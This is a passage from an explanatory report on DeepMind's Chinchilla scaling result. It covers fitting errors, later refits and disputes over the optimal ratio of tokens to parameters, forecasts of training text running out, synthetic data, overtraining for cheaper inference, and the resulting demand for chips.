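One cause is that when α and β differ, the loss curve is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other. A parabola is symmetrical, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola falls slightly to one side of the true minimum. The error is the same factor at every budget, so it shifts the recommended ratio but leaves the exponent correct.

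The range of model sizes also matters, because a parabola approximates the loss curve well only near its minimum. With DeepMind's rounded constants and a budget of 10²⁴ FLOPs, the optimal token count is 4.04 trillion. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* reports that the parabola gives an estimate of 4.02 trillion when the runs stay within a factor of two of the optimum, and 3.83 trillion when they extend to a factor of 16.

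The third cause is poor centring. Researchers must guess where the bottom of the valley is before choosing which models to train. If they guess wrong, the parabola's minimum misses the bottom even when the valley is symmetrical. If the guess gets steadily worse as budgets rise, the exponent is wrong too, and the error grows with extrapolation. Narrowing the range reduces the error from asymmetry but increases the error from poor centring, so choosing a different range can't fix both.

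The paper estimates the cost of using parabolas for Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train. It takes the losses of Meta's small runs from a published chart and fits them both with parabolas and directly with the loss formula. The parabolas gave an optimum with about 60% more tokens than the direct fit, and a correspondingly smaller model. If the direct fit is right, following the parabolas would waste 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million (90% range: $0.4 million to $2.9 million). The two methods nearly agreed after runs that were badly centred or barely curved were removed, which supports the paper's diagnosis.

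For Chinchilla's own data, the same analysis gives a much larger waste of 37.9%, or 12.5% after filtering. These figures are hard to reconcile with DeepMind's published result. The 63 billion parameters that DeepMind got from its parabolas would waste less than 1% of Gopher's compute budget under Epoch AI's refit (own calculation). The 37.9% probably reflects the method's fragility more than DeepMind's error.

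The paper recommends fitting the loss formula directly. The computer only has to search over α and β, because ordinary linear regression gives the best E, A and B for any given pair. This avoids the search over five constants at once that leads many researchers to consider direct fitting unstable.

### Whether the best ratio is constant

The compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters scales as compute to the power b − a, where a is the exponent for parameters and b is the exponent for tokens. For every tenfold increase in compute, Epoch AI's refit implies that the ratio falls by about 6%, while DeepMind's unrounded constants imply that it rises by about 22% (own calculations).

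Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested whether errors in counting parameters could explain the nearly constant ratio of training tokens to parameters. The sizes DeepMind states for its 50 models all differ from those given by a standard calculation based on each model's dimensions, by 7.4% on average and up to 15.2%. They refitted the scaling formula with the stated sizes, the standard ones and a third set from a calculation that nearly reproduces the stated sizes. The ratio stayed near 20 each time.

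Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the model sizes. Multiplying them all by the same number changed the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters but kept it constant across compute budgets, and random noise mainly increased the uncertainty. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters, up to 40 million, made the ratio rise or fall with compute because it changed small models proportionally more, much like the missing embeddings in the 2020 study. Exaggerating or compressing the differences between large and small models also made the ratio vary with compute. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla. Their tests make a simple counting error an unlikely explanation for the result, but they reuse DeepMind's training runs, so they can't establish that the same ratio holds for other data or much larger budgets.

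*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) adds a theoretical argument for equal scaling. Liu and Gore argue that α and β are both 1/3 for current language models. They attribute the data exponent to softmax, the function that converts a model's scores into probabilities, because its gradients fade predictably as predictions become confident. They attribute the size exponent to errors that are inversely proportional to the model's width or depth. If width and depth grow together, each is proportional to the cube root of the parameter count.

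The ratio of tokens to parameters is then constant, but its value depends on coefficients that vary with the data and the architecture. Equal scaling would therefore hold generally, while the figure of 20 tokens per parameter would be specific to DeepMind's setup. Liu and Gore show that their formula fits DeepMind's runs and those of another project, Farseer. They present it as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and a good fit with fixed exponents doesn't rule out slightly different ones.

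The conclusions drawn from the Farseer runs depend heavily on the analysis. The runs cover 404 combinations of model size and token count, with up to 6.4 billion parameters and 512 billion tokens. Liu and Gore find them consistent with a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, but *Predictable Scale* (2025), which introduced the runs, predicts that the best ratio rises steadily with compute. It cites the high ratios of recent Llama and Qwen models as support. This is weak evidence because developers often train small models for longer to get models that are cheaper to run.

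Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, find that the ratio falls. Their objection is to the shape of DeepMind's formula. It adds the penalties for limited size and limited text, which implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In the Farseer data, large models gain more from extra text. Videau and colleagues therefore raise the sum of the penalties to a power k:

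L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

DeepMind's formula is the special case k = 1. On the Farseer runs, the best fit is k = 0.41, and the average error in predicting the loss of larger models falls from 1.48% to 0.47%. Changing k alone doesn't move the optimum, because the loss is lowest wherever the sum inside the brackets is lowest. But fitting the new formula also changes the other constants, which moves the optimum.

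At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, DeepMind's formula fitted to the Farseer runs gives an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter, while the new formula gives 20 to 40. Videau and colleagues also estimated the optimum without assuming a formula, by finding where a 1% increase in model size and a 1% increase in training text would reduce the loss equally. Extending that trend gave a similar answer.

This seriously challenges the shape of the formula, but it is much weaker evidence about the ratio for large models. The budget of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs is nearly 5,000 times the largest in the main set of runs. On a second set of runs, which Videau and colleagues trained themselves, the new formula implies that the ratio rises with compute. They conclude that whether it rises or falls depends on the data and the architecture. On DeepMind's own runs, k is closer to 1 and the new formula is about as accurate as the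 old one. The 380 also does not correct Chinchilla's 20, because it comes from runs with different text and training settings.

### Data quality

According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek found in 2024 that the best number of training tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality data. This may be because a model learns more from each token of clean text, in which case more of any extra compute should go into making the model larger.

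The effect on the exponents looks modest. Schaipp gives DeepSeek's exponent for tokens as 0.475, which implies about 0.525 for model size. Even this small difference would reduce the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters by about 37% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute (own calculation).

According to Pearce and Song, DeepSeek suggested that data quality might explain part of the gap between Kaplan and DeepMind. Experiments by Porian and colleagues make a large role unlikely. When they repeated their corrections on OpenWebText2, a dataset similar to the one in Kaplan's 2020 study, the size exponent fell from 0.86 to 0.52 with no change in the training text.

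## How developers and forecasters used the result

After estimating the best model for Gopher's budget, Hoffmann and colleagues used the training-curve method to project what larger models would need. The last column shows roughly how many tokens the same compute would have called for under the 2020 rule.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | Multiple of Gopher's budget | Tokens | Tokens under the 2020 rule (own extrapolation) |
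|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 9.90 × 10²⁴ | 17 | 5.9 trillion | 0.4 trillion |
| 520 billion | 3.43 × 10²⁵ | 60 | 11.0 trillion | 0.6 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 221 | 21.2 trillion | 0.9 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ | 22,516 | 216.2 trillion | 3 trillion |

Chinchilla's rule made the supply of text a likely bottleneck, whereas the 2020 rule required so little extra text that developers had little reason to worry about running out. MassiveText, the dataset DeepMind used for Gopher and Chinchilla, held about 2.35 trillion tokens (own calculation from the number of passes through each part). That was nearly enough for the largest budget in the table under the 2020 rule, but only a ninth of what DeepMind projected for a model with 1 trillion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should put more effort into collecting large, high-quality datasets.

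Projections for a model with 1 trillion parameters are very uncertain. The loss formula gives about 110 trillion training tokens with DeepMind's original constants and 16 trillion with Epoch AI's refit (own calculations).

### When public text might run out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the amount of existing text. One projection of dataset growth extended the historical trend of more than 50% a year. The other started from a forecast of training compute and assumed, following Chinchilla, that the optimal number of tokens grows with the square root of compute.

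Forecasters estimated that the stock of high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers and filtered web pages, was about 9 trillion words and growing by 4% to 5% a year. On those figures, developers would probably use all of it before 2026. Lower-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050.

The latest revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) moved the most likely date for running out to 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. It estimated the usable stock at 300 trillion tokens (90% range: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). Two findings had raised the estimate. Carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than curated collections, which increased the estimate about fivefold. Models can also train on the same text several times without much harm, which increased it by a further factor of two to five. By then, Meta had trained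 Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the roughly 10 trillion that the 2022 forecast had counted as high quality.

The revision uses Chinchilla's ratio directly. If a model has one parameter for every 20 tokens, then N = D/20, and C = 6ND becomes C = 6D²/20. Solving for D gives

D = √(20C/6)

Under Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, a budget of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs corresponds to about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole usable stock of text by 2028. The final forecast weights this method and the historical trend equally. Villalobos and colleagues also used the ratio to estimate the sizes of undisclosed datasets. By this estimate, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs each, would each have been trained on about 13 trillion tokens.

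The date depends on how developers spend their compute. With a ratio five times Chinchilla's, the same budget uses √5 (about 2.2) times as much text, and the stock runs out a year earlier, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. Under a simple model of developers' profits, even 100 times Chinchilla's ratio could make sense, in which case the text would have run out in 2025. That doesn't seem to have happened, at least among developers who disclose their figures. *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), had no entry above 40 trillion tokens in February 2026.

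Private messages and closed social media could triple the stock of text to 3 quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. Using this text would also raise serious privacy and legal problems.

After the text ran out, developers could still make progress for a time by training larger models on the same text. Using DeepMind's loss formula, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains equivalent to about 100 times more compute before levelling off. With Epoch AI's corrected constants, the limit is about 56 times (own calculation).

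### Repeated and synthetic text

Larger models might do worse than level off. DeepMind's formula doesn't distinguish between new and repeated text, and in *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) propose one that does. With D for all the tokens seen in training and U for the unique ones, it is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = P/N^α + Q/D^β + R × N^γ/U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and P, Q and R are fitted constants. The first two terms of h correspond to DeepMind's penalties for limited size and limited training. The third is a penalty for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. This penalty grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of unique text. If the amount of text is fixed, increasing model size beyond some point therefore makes the model worse, even with unlimited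 compute, whereas in DeepMind's formula a larger model trained on the same text always does better.

Bryant and Liu tested the formula on four sets of their own runs, which covered images, a physics simulation and short stories, and on five published sets of language-model runs. For each set, they predicted the runs with the most compute or the most unique data from the remaining runs. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. The evidence for large language models is still limited, because one of the two failures was on the short stories, the only language experiment they ran themselves, and only one of the published sets includes repeated text.

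Developers can also use the formula to weigh the price of new text against the price of compute. When new text is free, Chinchilla's split between model size and training data is best. As new text gets more expensive, it is better to collect less and train on it more times.

Synthetic text written by AI models could change the forecast more, because the stock of text would no longer be fixed. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. They considered the evidence for training on such text to be mixed. Repeated training on model output can make a model's writing more uniform and less realistic, but synthetic data works well where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming.

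Some developers now use synthetic data on a large scale. *Synthetic pretraining tracker* lists 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens out of 10 trillion for Microsoft's Phi-4, about 8 trillion out of 17 trillion for Arcee's Trinity Large, and 2.5 trillion out of 25 trillion for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano.

Much of this text is rewritten web pages. For Nemotron, NVIDIA used a model with 3 billion active parameters to turn web pages into 2.1 trillion new tokens. Generating them took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, or around 2% of the compute used to train Nemotron 3 Nano (own calculation, which leaves out reading the original pages). Producing synthetic text can thus take little compute compared with training. But rewriting a page adds little new information, so its main benefit is probably better use of existing text rather than a larger supply.

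The reported gains are still large. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* cites one project that trained 7.7 times faster on rephrased web pages and another that used better filtering to make training about eight times as efficient per token. If an eightfold gain held for large models, it would delay a shortage of training text by roughly three years at the growth rate in the 2024 forecast (own calculation). The forecast may already include some of that gain, because it counts only text good enough to train on.

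### How much text developers use

Developers of open-weight models first moved towards Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters and then went far past it. According to Epoch AI data, BLOOM and GLM-130B, released a few months after Chinchilla, used only 2 and 3 tokens per parameter. In 2023, Meta's LLaMA-65B used 22 and Falcon-180B used 19. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of tokens to active parameters grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to August 2025, and that recent models used about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio.

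| Model | Released | Tokens | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 8 billion | 8 billion | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 405 billion | 405 billion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 671 billion | 37 billion | 22 | 400 |
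| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion, including images | 1 trillion | 32 billion | about 30 | about 950 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 744 billion | 40 billion | 38 | about 710 |

Developers have exceeded Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters by the most in small models. Llama 3 8B trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, and Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B trained on 60,000. Large models stay closer to Chinchilla's ratio because training them for longer costs so much. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 39 tokens per parameter, but even that may not be overtraining, since the best ratio seems to vary with the data and the architecture.

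DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. GLM-5 has 256 experts and uses eight at a time. In an ordinary model, the parameter count determines both the compute per token and how much the model can store. In a mixture-of-experts model, the active parameters determine the compute per token, but all the parameters add to what the model can store.

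DeepMind's experiments covered only ordinary models, so neither ratio is directly comparable with Chinchilla's 20. Kimi K2.5's ratio is close to Chinchilla's if total parameters are counted, but nearly 50 times as high if only active parameters are. DeepMind's projection for a trillion-parameter model doesn't apply to Kimi K2.5 either. Kimi K2.5 has that many parameters, but its training took about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs (own calculation), less than a twentieth of the projected compute.

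Part of the 3.1-fold annual growth must therefore come from the switch to mixture-of-experts models. But the ratio also rose among ordinary models of similar size, from 29 for Llama 2 70B in 2023 to 248 for Qwen2.5-72B in 2024.

### Why developers train past the optimum

Chinchilla's rule ignores the cost of running a model after training. A smaller model is cheaper to run, as Hoffmann and colleagues already pointed out in 2022. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated how this changes the best size. Running a model requires only the forward pass, which takes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, so

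total compute ≈ 6ND + 2N × (tokens processed in use)

The tokens a model processes in use include users' prompts and the model's answers. Sardana and colleagues fix the loss and look for the lowest total compute that reaches it, the reverse of DeepMind's approach.

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" describes a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects the model to process 2 trillion tokens in use. A model with 7 billion parameters can reach the same loss if it trains on about twice as much text. The figures below were calculated for this report with DeepMind's original, unrounded constants.

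| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.62 trillion | 1.33 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | 4.8 × 10²² | 5.6 × 10²² |
| Compute in use (FLOPs) | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total (FLOPs) | 10.0 × 10²² | 8.4 × 10²² |

The smaller model takes 16% more compute to train but only a little over half as much to run. Sardana and colleagues put the overall saving at 17%. The compute saved in use makes up for the extra training after about 630 billion tokens. With Epoch AI's corrected constants, the overall saving rises to about 28% (own calculations).

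The same method gives a rough idea of the trade-off behind Llama 3 8B. With the corrected constants, a compute-optimal model with the same loss would have about 34 billion parameters and take less than a fifth of the training compute. The 8-billion-parameter model uses less compute per token, which would offset its extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens of use (own calculations). Google processes about 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). At that rate, 11 trillion tokens take less than three hours.

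These calculations apply the loss formula at much higher ratios than DeepMind tested, since nearly all of its runs used at most about 100 tokens per parameter. To test higher ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss kept falling up to the highest ratio they tried for each model, which was 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and at most 1,000 for the others. But it fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts, so the true break-even point for Llama 3 8B is probably later than 11 trillion tokens.

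Choosing a smaller model can cut cost by a much larger percentage than it cuts FLOPs. A model reads a prompt all at once but writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the parameters from memory at each step, which lowers utilisation. Sardana and colleagues assume 50% utilisation in training and 1% when the model is writing. If a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters processes 2 trillion tokens in use, switching to the size with the lowest total compute would save only about 1% of the FLOPs. But the 70-billion-parameter model would cost 36% more than the cheapest model of equal quality. The assumed 1% utilisation is probably too low for large providers today, because they serve many users at once and can fetch the parameters once for all of them.

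### Demand for chips

Chinchilla's rule leaves the training budget unchanged, so the savings come when people use the model. At 2 bytes per parameter, Gopher takes up 560 GB and Chinchilla 140 GB. One copy of Gopher needs at least 17 TPU v4 chips just to hold its parameters, while Chinchilla needs at least five (own calculation). Chinchilla also needs a quarter as much compute per token as Gopher.

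Making models cheaper to use can raise total demand. The price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens processed worldwide was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that by November, the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

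Using a smaller model saves a smaller share of memory on long tasks, because the chips must also store intermediate results for every token in a conversation. Epoch AI calculates that Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 GB, which all users on a system share, and that a conversation of 128,000 tokens adds about 4.5 GB per user. Above about 110 such users, the conversations take up more memory than the parameters (own calculation).

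Villalobos and colleagues used Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to calculate that public text would support a training run of up to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. At 40% utilisation, such a run would occupy about 2.3 million of Google's Ironwood TPUs for nine months (own calculation). For comparison, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs of all types in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Sardana and colleagues instead used Chinchilla's loss formula to estimate how developers should divide compute between training a model and running it.

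Other hardware forecasts are based on observed trends and don't use the Chinchilla result. For example, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs were getting about 1.4 times longer each year and would reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. Developers would then need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

Spending has risen sharply since 2022. The largest cloud companies were on course to invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

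No comparison isolates Chinchilla's effect on this demand from the effects of ChatGPT (released eight months after the paper), reasoning models (which write long chains of text before they answer) and rising investment in general. Growth in use has far outweighed the direct saving in compute. Tenfold annual growth in the number of tokens would cancel out the fourfold reduction in compute per token from Gopher to Chinchilla in about seven months (own calculation).
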